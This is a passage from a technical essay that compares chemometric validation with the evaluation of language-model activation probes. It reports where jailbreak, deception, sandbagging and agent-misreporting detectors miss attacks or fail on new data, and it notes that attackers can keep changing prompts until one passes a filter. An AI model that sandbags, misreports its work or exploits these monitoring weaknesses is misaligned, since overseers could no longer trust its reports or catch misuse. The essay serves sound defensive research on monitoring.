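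Papers often call a random split external validation, even though both parts come from the same dataset. *Detection of Adulterants in Powdered Foods Using Near-Infrared Spectroscopy and Chemometrics* describes splitting one dataset in two as a classical form of external validation, and gives the example of 315 samples split into 171 for calibration and 144 for prediction. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which is about predicting the effects of chemicals from their structure, explains that completely new datasets are best, but researchers divide the data they have because experimental data are scarce.

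*Infrared Spectrometry as a High-Throughput Phenotyping Technology to Predict Complex Traits* shows how much the number of independently tested models depends on the definition of "independent". Of 112 livestock papers, 32 reported testing on an independent dataset, but only 17 had held out a whole farm, herd, year, batch or similar group. The other 15 had split their data by animal or record, so animals from the same herd could be in both the training and test sets. Medical reviewers can be stricter. *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people* counts random splits as internal validation, and by that standard only 8.6% of the models it covers had external validation.

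When one collection is split to build and test a first-year model, Davies expects the result to be too optimistic, but usually not by much, except for very variable products. That may be fair for Davies's example, a crop from one island. Deceptive text is likely to differ greatly between sources, so a developer shouldn't assume that the overestimate is small.

### How often chemists meet the standard

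*AI-Driven Food Fraud Detection Systems* (Meneses Quelal, Pilamunga Hurtado and Burbano Pulles, 2026) examined 83 publications from 2021 to 2026 and found no external validation in 68 of them. None of the 83 had validated a method across laboratories. Three of the 68 were review articles, so the fairer count is 65 of 80 studies, or 81%. The external validation in the other 15 varied in rigour. Some had held back a range of concentrations from the same laboratory batch, or run blind tests on samples the same team had prepared.

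The review also tested whether very high accuracy is a sign of overfitting. Median accuracy was 100% in studies with external validation and 99.6% in those without it. This doesn't show that accuracy stays high on new samples, because Meneses Quelal and colleagues used the highest accuracy each study reported, which could be an internal result even when the study also had an external one. Comparing internal and external accuracy within a study is more informative, and the results vary widely. The accuracy of one method for detecting adulterated camellia oil fell from 99.56% to 97.80% on 500 blind samples, while that of a logistic model in another study fell from about 99% to 69%.

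They recommend that every study freeze its model, test it on independently collected samples, and report the internal result minus the external one. Probe developers could report the same difference in AUROC.

### Whole-leaf tea and dried citrus peel

A study of tea shows that a new production batch can affect the results from one measurement method while barely changing those from another. In *An AI-Assisted Workflow for Tea Product Discrimination and Moisture Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise ten commercial teas from near-infrared spectra. They measured whole and ground leaves with two portable spectrometers, a handheld one that read five spots on each sample and one that rotated the sample while scanning it. For each combination of leaf form and spectrometer, they built models on 80 samples and tested them on 40 others from the same purchase.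 They then applied the models, without refitting, to 50 samples from another production batch of the same teas.

| Samples and spectrometer | Classifier | Accuracy, same purchase | Accuracy, new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaves, handheld | PLS-DA | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Whole leaves, handheld | Support vector machine | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Ground leaves, handheld | PLS-DA | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ground leaves, handheld | Support vector machine | 1.00 | 1.00 |
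| Whole or ground, rotating | Either | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test sets are small, and the fall from 0.80 to 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But the models that predicted moisture from the same spectra also did worst on whole leaves with the handheld device, where the better model's error nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.80 percentage points. Leaf size and shape may vary between batches, and grinding removes that variation. The rotating platform may help by averaging over more leaves, although that instrument also covers different wavelengths.

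The moisture models also show the value of splitting by group. For all eight models, the error on the random hold-out was lower than the error on the new batch. When Luo and colleagues cross-validated by leaving out one whole tea at a time, the estimated error was higher for every model, and it was below the new-batch error for only four. Leaving out groups can thus give a more cautious estimate before new samples arrive, but that estimate may still be too low.

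All the new samples came from the same ten products and manufacturers. Luo and colleagues therefore make no claim about other teas or producers. They also trained separate models for each spectrometer, so the perfect scores on the second one don't show that a model trained on one spectrometer would work on another.

Accuracy can also stay high on samples from new suppliers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mould deterioration monitoring of Citri Reticulatae Pericarpium using Vis/NIR imaging*, trained a neural network to grade mould on dried citrus peel, using 600 samples bought in October 2025. Its accuracy was 96.1% in cross-validation and 94.3% on 150 samples bought from other distributors in December. This test, too, was only partly independent, because the laboratory and camera were the same and ambiguous samples were excluded or reassessed under the grading rules.

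### Google's probes on new kinds of prompt

Kramár and colleagues planned for differences between training and use when they tested probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained on some kinds of prompt, set the threshold on fewer, and tested on more:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
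| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised in a narrative | No | No | Yes |

Even the ordinary prompts differed between the sets. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. Validation used only non-coding prompts, and the test used only coding prompts. This is a harder test than a random split because the threshold also has to work on data unlike the data used to set it.

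For each probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The next table shows the error rates at these thresholds, in percent. The last row gives the error rates of a language model instructed to classify the prompts.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
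|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
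| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

**Long prompts.** An attention probe averages over tokens but learns to give some more weight than others. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 50 harmful tokens make up half of the weighted average if each weighs 19 times as much as an ordinary one. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they would need to weigh about 18,000 times as much. Weights learned on short prompts are therefore far too small, which is a likely reason why the probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks. (The paper also describes the probe's problem as flagging too many long prompts, but it flagged none of the harmless ones.)

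The new designs avoid this dilution by using the highest scores among tokens or short windows. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, found a similar solution after trying about 2,500 designs. Probes using five of the new designs missed 1.7% to 7.8% of long attacks and flagged less than 2% of long harmless prompts.

Taking maxima isn't enough by itself. One probe with 20 separate maxima missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The false positives may be partly due to the probe's threshold, which was set using short prompts.

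Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the long prompts' activations didn't fit in accelerator memory.

The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of the disguised attacks. The linear probe with the running average caught more of both, but largely because it flagged more inputs overall, including three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed a fifth of the disguised attacks, so the difficulty isn't specific to probes.

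The long-prompt result provides only limited external validation. Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by combining short requests with public code, so these are not real long conversations. Nearly all the miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests 231 test prompts. They also placed requests at three positions within the code, so there may be only 77 different requests.

The researchers also compared designs on the test results before selecting one, so the selected design's figures are probably slightly optimistic. They trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Choosing the seed this way lowered the test error by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical seed, while switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

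### Deception probes on other datasets

The researcher who ran the sandbagging experiment described earlier published a wider test of deception probes in August 2026. It used three datasets that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had built from the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One contains role-play, one contains reports that hide or admit insider trading, and one contains honest or deliberately weak exam answers. The researcher fed these texts to five smaller models, trained a logistic probe on each dataset for each model, and tested every probe on the other two datasets, which gave 30 cross-dataset results.

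Within a dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets it was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful prompts had also failed on new datasets, but their results left open whether a new threshold would help. A new threshold would not help here, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones at any threshold.

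The 30 results come from only three datasets, and the five models read the same texts, so they are not 30 independent tests. They also don't contradict Apollo Research's AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, which came from the larger model and from probes trained on other data. In addition, the small models were reading another model's lies, not producing their own, so a probe that detects a model's own intention to deceive might have had nothing to detect.

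The internal results were uncertain too. The role-play data has only 84 honest dialogues, and a single random split gave AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. One within-dataset check gave 0.9365, below the minimum of 0.94 that the researcher had set in advance, but the researcher went ahead anyway. That shortfall is too small to explain a fall to near chance.

### What an AUROC well below 0.5 means

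The exam answers are the sandbagging data discussed earlier, on which the probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.019 for 512 honest and 420 deceptive answers, so even 0.273 is about 12 standard deviations below that. The probes did pick up something related to the labels, but it was associated with deception in the role-play and with honesty in the exam answers.

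Reversing the scores would raise these AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but this again requires labels from the new data, and reversed scores would do worse on the original data. Without the reversal, the detector would mostly flag honest answers.

The deceptive and honest answers came mostly from different exams, so the reversal may have occurred because the role-play probe scored one exam's subject matter higher. It therefore doesn't show that the probe has found a direction for honesty.

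Averages can hide such cases. The mean of all 30 results is 0.468, but the five role-play results average 0.21 and the other 25 average 0.52. A mean near 0.5 can come from probes that all perform at chance or from a mixture of useful and reversed ones, so developers should report the result for each pair of training and test data separately.

Cho and colleagues found a similar reversal in probes for correct answers. Their probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of made-up answers, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. They point out that the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of magnitude 0.08, but that can't fully explain the low scores. If the activations varied equally in all directions, a cosine of −0.08 would lower the AUROC only to about 0.43. Values near 0.2 require correlated dimensions,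 which let a probe respond to differences its weights don't directly point at.

### Training on the expected variation

The chemists' first remedy is to include the variation they expect in the training set. For an agricultural model, Davies says independent samples come from "next year". Chemists test the existing model on the new harvest, then add that harvest to the training data, so the training set grows and each harvest still provides one independent test. Current wheat models are trained on thousands of samples.

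In the earlier example, training on 20 batches per class instead of one would raise the typical AUROC on new batches from 0.56 to 0.70, because most of the random shifts average out. The useful dimension alone would give 0.76. A random hold-out from the same batches would still give too high an estimate, about 0.83.

Cho and colleagues tried the equivalent for probes that detect correct answers. They first trained the probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other sets of questions, covering science, common sense and fact-checking. Across eight models, the mean AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. When they trained the probes on three datasets together, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.91 on the five models that had been trained to follow instructions. The largest gain was on Mistral 7B, from 0.39 to 0.81. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They are the only models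 in this comparison with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones not trained to follow instructions, so either difference could explain their lower scores.

Each test used a dataset left out of the joint training, so the improvement is evidence of transfer to a new dataset, the second level in the table of independence.

The comparison doesn't establish that the variety of training data caused the improvement. The single-dataset probes were all trained on TruthfulQA, whose focus on misconceptions may make it unusually poor preparation for ordinary questions. The joint training added datasets that may resemble the test data more closely. A fairer comparison would include a probe trained on the best single dataset of the three, with the same total number of examples. The size of the gain is also uncertain. For Qwen2 1.5B, the main results give a single-dataset AUROC of 0.53, but figures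 in an appendix average 0.65, which would reduce the gain from 0.32 to 0.20.

Cho and colleagues also found that probes transferred better with fewer components. On Qwen2 7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA with all 3,584 dimensions scored 0.50 on the science questions and 0.47 on the common-sense ones. With five PLS components, it scored 0.64 and 0.61. A developer can therefore improve transfer somewhat without collecting more data, though joint training improved it more.

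The averages cover only datasets of questions with supplied answers. Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval because its format is so different. The averages therefore don't show that joint training helps with a new format, a model's own answers or deliberate deception. The Gemma 3 probes that improved on unseen writing styles after training on other styles were tested on something closer to deception, but their test data also differed from their training data in only a limited way.

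The number of test datasets also limits the evidence. If a probe's AUROC varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.15, its mean over three datasets has a standard error of about 0.09, however many texts each contains. Adding a fourth dataset would then be more useful than adding thousands of texts to the first three. A developer who follows Davies's order would record the existing probe's result on the fourth dataset before adding any of it to the training data.

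## Setting the threshold and reporting error rates

A detector in use needs a threshold, which determines how many cases it misses and how many false alarms people have to handle.

### Why a halfway cut-off is rarely right

According to Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 68 studies, the usual cut-off in PLS-DA lies halfway between the means of the two groups. For classes of equal size coded 0 and 1, that is about 0.5. Researchers rarely stated which rule they had used.

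The halfway point is a good choice if both classes have the same spread, are equally common in use, and are equally costly to misclassify. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 0 and *D*. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*t* = *D*/2 + ln(*K*)/*D*

where *K* is the number of negatives per positive in use, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. The table uses *D* = 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

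| Situation | Best threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, equal costs | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 positive in 1,000, equal costs | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1 positive in 1,000, a miss costs 100 times as much | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |

When positives are this rare and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to raise almost no alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad, more alarms are worth raising, but the halfway cut-off would still produce ten times too many false alarms.

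A difference in spread between the classes also moves the best cut-off. In a made-up example from Lee and colleagues, one class is more scattered than the other, and a cut-off of 0.6 separates them perfectly, while 0.5 misclassifies some samples.

Chemometrics software can account for how common each class is and how serious each kind of error is. Eigenvector's *Plsdthres*, for instance, fits a normal curve to each class's predictions and finds the threshold with the fewest expected errors. It treats the classes as equally common and the errors as equally serious unless the user specifies otherwise. In *NMR Metabolomics in Serum Fingerprinting of Schizophrenia Patients in a Serbian Cohort*, Simić, Todorović and colleagues (2022) used a threshold of this type, 0.41, to identify patients from blood spectra. *Plsdthres* fits its curves to the training samples, but a probe may have overfitted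 those samples, so held-out scores are safer.

A developer can also set two thresholds and treat the scores between them as uncertain. *Sensor for Rapid In-Field Classification of Cannabis Samples Based on Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* describes a classifier that misclassified 14.9% of its calibration spectra. When the 6.4% of spectra with the least certain predictions were set aside, the error rate on the rest fell to 13.0%, which implies that about 43% of the predictions set aside were wrong. Kramár and colleagues similarly sent the cases their Gemini probe was uncertain about to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent on, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

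### Setting a threshold for a false positive budget

Few developers can quantify the harm of a missed deception. Kramár and colleagues chose weights for the errors, but a common alternative is to decide what false positive rate is acceptable and find the threshold that achieves it on harmless validation data.

Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of at most 5% and has 100 independent harmless conversations. If the developer sets the threshold so that five of them score above it, the true false positive rate will exceed 5% about 62% of the time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that keeps the true rate within the limit with 95% confidence. If *j* of *m* harmless conversations score above the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds a limit of *α* equals the chance of getting at most *j* heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads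 with probability *α*. The stricter rule allows only one of 100 conversations to score above the threshold. For 372 conversations, it allows 11, compared with 18 if the developer simply allowed up to 5% of them.

A small validation set therefore forces a high threshold. With 69 negatives and a 5% false positive budget, no negative may score above the threshold. The expected false positive rate is then 1/70, or 1.4%, so most of the budget goes unused. Gao had 69 negatives when testing a detector that used both activations and text to identify high-stakes requests. Its AUROC was 0.957, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it caught only 64% of positives, with a false positive rate of 0.7%.

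With fewer than 59 negatives, even a threshold equal to their highest score can't guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 negatives, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Thresholds that fail on new data

These guarantees assume that later conversations resemble the validation data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on data that didn't. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 of the ordinary instructions in Dolly and applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. They then set new thresholds on separate ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the results for a logistic probe on four chat models, with AUROC and detection averaged over 12 types of jailbreak.

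| Model | AUROC | Real prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold for 5% | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

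The Dolly thresholds flagged two to four times as many harmless prompts as intended. Chance can't easily explain this, since Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold set on 200 prompts should rarely flag more than about 9% of harmless prompts. A likelier reason is that Dolly had also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless prompts used to train the probe, so the probe gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores. The low thresholds that caused these extra false alarms also contributed to the high detection rates in the fourth column.

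Averages over attack types also hide near-total failures. On Llama 2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.882 for one attack type, SAA, but caught only 0.2% of these attacks at the 5% threshold. Another detector in the study, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.942 for the same attacks. It caught 11% of them at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

Such a jump can occur when attacks have very similar scores. The SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the text added after it. If every attack had the same score, higher than the scores of 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but the detector would catch no attacks at a false positive rate of 5% and all of them at 7%. In general, a detector that catches no attacks at a false positive rate of *α* can still have an AUROC as high as 1 − *α*, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could miss every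 attack at a false positive rate of 1%.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can be a mistake. Gao trained a probe for predicting refusals to rank well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 versus 0.934), but at a threshold set to allow 10% false positives, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a version designed for a 5% false positive rate did worse than the original, catching 57% instead of 72%.

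### Alarms per turn and detections per trajectory

*AgentDecept* tests whether AI agents report honestly on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox. A trajectory is the full record of one such task, usually with many turns. An open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processed the trajectories of Gemini agents, and a probe on its activations scored each token for falsification, meaning explicit false claims about what the agent had found or done. Each trajectory's score was its highest token score. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 comes from 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories, and the intervals below are based on these counts.

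| False positive rate per neutral turn | Positive trajectories detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 9% to 34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 41% to 71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91% to 100% |

A separate detector used three probes, each for a different kind of deception, and raised an alarm if any of them did. It caught 35.9% of positive trajectories at the 2% setting.

The two rates in the table use different units. The probe gets many chances to detect a deceptive trajectory, but it also gets many chances to raise a false alarm in an honest one. If each turn has a false alarm probability of *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is

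1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The benchmark's trajectories average 16 turns and can have up to 60. At a false alarm rate of 2% per turn, an honest trajectory would have a 28% chance of at least one false alarm over 16 turns and a 70% chance over 60.

Turns in the same trajectory are not independent, and Gao points out that without independence the rate per trajectory can lie anywhere between *p* and *np*. For 16 turns, that is between 2% and 32%. If the reported AUROC of 0.979 compares whole trajectories, it narrows this range. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of the positive trajectories scored below the threshold, so any negative trajectory above it outranked all of them. If a share *f* of negative trajectories exceeded the threshold, the AUROC could be at most 1 − 0.432*f*, so *f* was at most about 4.9%. False alarms were probably concentrated in a few honest trajectories, or occurred in the neutral turns of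 deceptive ones.

The same argument gives no limit for the 5% setting, because no positive trajectory scored below that threshold. If turns were independent, this setting would flag 56% of honest 16-turn trajectories, so detecting every positive trajectory could mean many false alarms. A developer can measure the actual false alarm rate by scoring complete honest trajectories, and should use those scores to set the threshold if each trajectory gets one review.

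A threshold set on the right unit can still fail on new tasks. Gao grouped ten attempts by an agent at the same task into one case and set thresholds for a 10% false positive rate per case. On new tasks, two detectors flagged 14 and 15 of 75 cases, or 19% and 20%. If the new tasks had resembled the validation tasks, a detector would have flagged 14 or more cases only about 0.2% of the time. A third detector had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold.

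### Base rates and the share of true alarms

The person who reviews alarms needs to know how many of them are true. This share, called the precision or positive predictive value, is

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of positives among all cases, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 conversations, it catches 50 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 50 of the 1,049 alarms are true, a precision of about 4.8%. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. For half of the alarms to be true when one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

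*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates the precision of a detector that uses activations to identify failed agent runs. At a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. Both figures correspond to a sensitivity of about 63%, so the drop in precision comes entirely from the lower base rate.

Low precision is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes few resources. In the first example, a second detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would keep 45 true alarms and 10 false ones, raising precision to 82%. This assumes the two detectors make independent errors, which is optimistic if the same kinds of harmless text confuse both.

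### How many test samples an error rate needs

Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, studied how many samples are needed to train and test a classifier. From about 2,550 Raman spectra of single cells, they drew small training sets and used the remaining cells to measure performance. With about 20 training cells per class, the classifier recognized 90% of white blood cells. But measuring a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% interval no wider than 10 percentage points would take 141 test cells of that type, about seven times the number used for training.

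They conclude that a good but imperfect classifier usually needs 75 to 100 test samples. Even if it gets 90 of 100 right, the 95% interval runs from 83% to 94%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives almost the same result. For *k* successes in *n* independent trials, its limits are

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Comparing two classifiers takes more test samples than evaluating one. Beleites and colleagues calculate that each classifier needs at least 100 positive test samples for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity has improved from 75% to 90%. If someone tested the old classifier on 25, the chance would be only 62%, even with unlimited samples for the new one. Probe developers can run both probes on the same stored activations, and this paired comparison needs fewer samples.

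The recommended 75 to 100 samples are reasonable for estimating a probe's sensitivity, but far too few for verifying a strict false positive rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent negatives is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest rate compatible with seeing no false alarms at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* for small rates.

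| Highest rate to rule out | Independent negatives needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 harmless conversations, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations, again with no false alarms. Estimating the rate precisely takes more data than putting an upper limit on it. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations give an estimate of 1.0%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

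The bound also applies only to data like the validation data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that compares texts instead of reading activations. The filter raised no alarms on 192 harmless validation cases, which would normally mean a false alarm rate of at most about 1.5%. On harmless cases with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another.

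### What to report

The most useful thing to add to a reported percentage is the number of cases it was calculated from. "No false alarms" could mean none in 20 conversations or none in 3,000, and readers who know which can calculate a confidence interval themselves.

The counts should be of independent samples. *Diagnosis of a model of Duchenne muscular dystrophy in blood serum* reports 100% sensitivity and 87.0% specificity on 185 spectra, but these came from only four donors. Four correct diagnoses out of four is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 47%. Similarly, 300 harmless prompts made by paraphrasing 30 requests ten times each may only show that the false positive rate is below about 10%. If the samples come in groups, the developer can compute a confidence interval by repeatedly redrawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time, as Gao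 did with 5,000 repetitions.

The results table needs a separate row, with counts, for each test dataset and type of attack. One of Gao's detectors had an overall false positive rate of 2.7% at the 5% threshold, but both of its false alarms occurred in tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3% (2 of 14 cases). Two false alarms are weak evidence of a problem with Slack, but the overall rate alone would not have shown that both occurred there.

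The report should give the threshold, the rule and data used to set it, and whether an alarm refers to a token, a turn or a whole conversation. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting both the intended false positive rate and the rate measured on realistic traffic, as well as the detection rate for each type of attack at a 1% false positive rate. Readers can calculate the precision if the report also estimates how common positives are in use. If nobody knows the base rate, the developer can give the precision for several plausible values, such as one case in 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

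## Unfamiliar inputs, changed models and re-validation

A threshold set on validation data is reliable only while later inputs resemble that data and the language model stays the same. Chemists have methods for recognising unfamiliar samples and for moving a classifier to a new instrument, and similar methods exist for activation detectors.

### Why every input gets a class

A two-class linear probe compares its score with a threshold, so it assigns every activation to one of the two classes, even an activation that is nothing like those from the training texts. Moving an activation in any direction perpendicular to the probe's weights leaves the score unchanged, and an activation with 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions like this. Moving it along the weights, away from the threshold, pushes a logistic probe's probability closer to 0 or 1. A score of 10 becomes a probability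 of 99.995%, even if no training text ever scored above 3.

In 2008, nearly 300,000 infants in China fell ill from milk products that contained melamine, an industrial chemical. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine to hide the dilution. The standard protein test measures nitrogen and multiplies it by 6.38, the usual factor for milk. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram counts as about 4.25 grams of protein. If dilution had removed 6 grams of protein from each litre, adding 1.4 grams of melamine per litre would have restored the reading.

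A classifier trained on the spectra of whole and watered milk would have to put melamine-laced milk in one of those two classes, and nothing in its training would make the answer meaningful. A jailbreak detector can have the same problem, because attackers can keep changing a prompt until it passes a filter, and the resulting prompt may resemble neither of the detector's training classes.

### Hotelling's T² and the Q residual

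Chemists can check whether a sample is familiar by fitting principal components to known samples. Let *m* be the mean of those samples. Component *a* has a direction *p*ₐ of length 1, and a sample's score on it is *t*ₐ = *p*ₐ·(*x* − *m*). The scores of the known samples have variance *λ*ₐ. With *A* components, the model reconstructs a sample as

x̂ = *m* + *t*₁*p*₁ + … + *t*_A *p*_A

Hotelling's *T*² measures how far out the sample lies within the model's directions:

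*T*² = *t*₁²/*λ*₁ + … + *t*_A²/*λ*_A

The *Q* residual measures what lies outside those directions. It is the squared length of the part that the model fails to reconstruct:

*Q* = ‖*x* − x̂‖²

For example, a model of readings at two wavelengths, with the means subtracted, might have one component in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The known samples have a variance of 4 along this component and 0.01 perpendicular to it. If they are normally distributed, 5% have a *T*² above 3.84 and 5% a *Q* above 0.038.

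| Sample | Readings | Score *t* | *T*² | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2, 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Far out along the component | 6.0, 8.0 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Off the component | 2.0, 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would give the ordinary sample and the one off the component the same score, but *Q* separates them clearly. The sample far out along the component has a *Q* of zero, so *T*² is needed as well to detect it. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that, for principal components in general, a point can be arbitrarily far from the training data and still have no reconstruction error.

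Melamine has its own absorption bands, so enough of it would produce a spectrum that the components of genuine milk can't reconstruct. *Q* would rise, even if the chemist had never measured melamine. A small amount might change the spectrum by less than the ordinary residual.

### Distances between activations

A developer can compute both distances for pooled activations by fitting the components to familiar conversations. The limits should be set on familiar conversations that were not used for fitting, because *Q* overfits easily. If the activations were independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, 299 components fitted to 300 texts would reconstruct those texts perfectly, but about 93% of a new text's squared distance from the mean would remain in *Q*, even if the text came from the same source. Outlier dimensions can also dominate *Q*, so the choice of scaling matters too.

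If the model keeps every component, *T*² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *m*)

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the familiar samples. Several tools for language models use this distance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes it from the mean of the safe training texts and from the mean of the unsafe ones, and flags an input as unfamiliar if even the smaller distance exceeds a limit. *TrajGuard* (2026) first reduces the activations to principal components, as in *T*², and then measures distances to benign and malicious examples separately.

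The evidence that such distances detect misbehaviour is encouraging but limited. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark with seven kinds of language model failure. The strongest baseline could still miss most failures.

The directions included in the distance also matter. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how much the last token's activation changes from one layer to the next, and reports that the most telling anomalies appear in dimensions that normally vary little. A *T*² based on a few leading components could miss such anomalies, while *Q* would include them. But *Q* adds up unscaled squares, so noisier dimensions could still hide them.

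An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily harmful, so a large distance is a better reason for a second check than for an alarm. A small distance doesn't prove that an input is safe, because an attack can resemble familiar text in every direction the model covers.

### The authentication debate

Chemists disagree about whether two-class methods are suitable for authentication, which means checking that a product matches its label. Rodionova, Titova and Pomerantsev (2016) argue in *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication* that these methods are unsuitable, mainly because they can't properly classify samples that belong to none of the predefined classes. For example, a laboratory that has collected genuine olive oil still can't collect every substance that someone might add to it.

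The alternative is to model the genuine class alone. The best-known method is SIMCA (soft independent modelling of class analogy), which fits a separate component model to each class and accepts a sample if its distances from that model are small enough. A sample can fit one class, several or none. Rodionova and colleagues compared PLS-DA with a version called data-driven SIMCA, which combines the two distances into one number:

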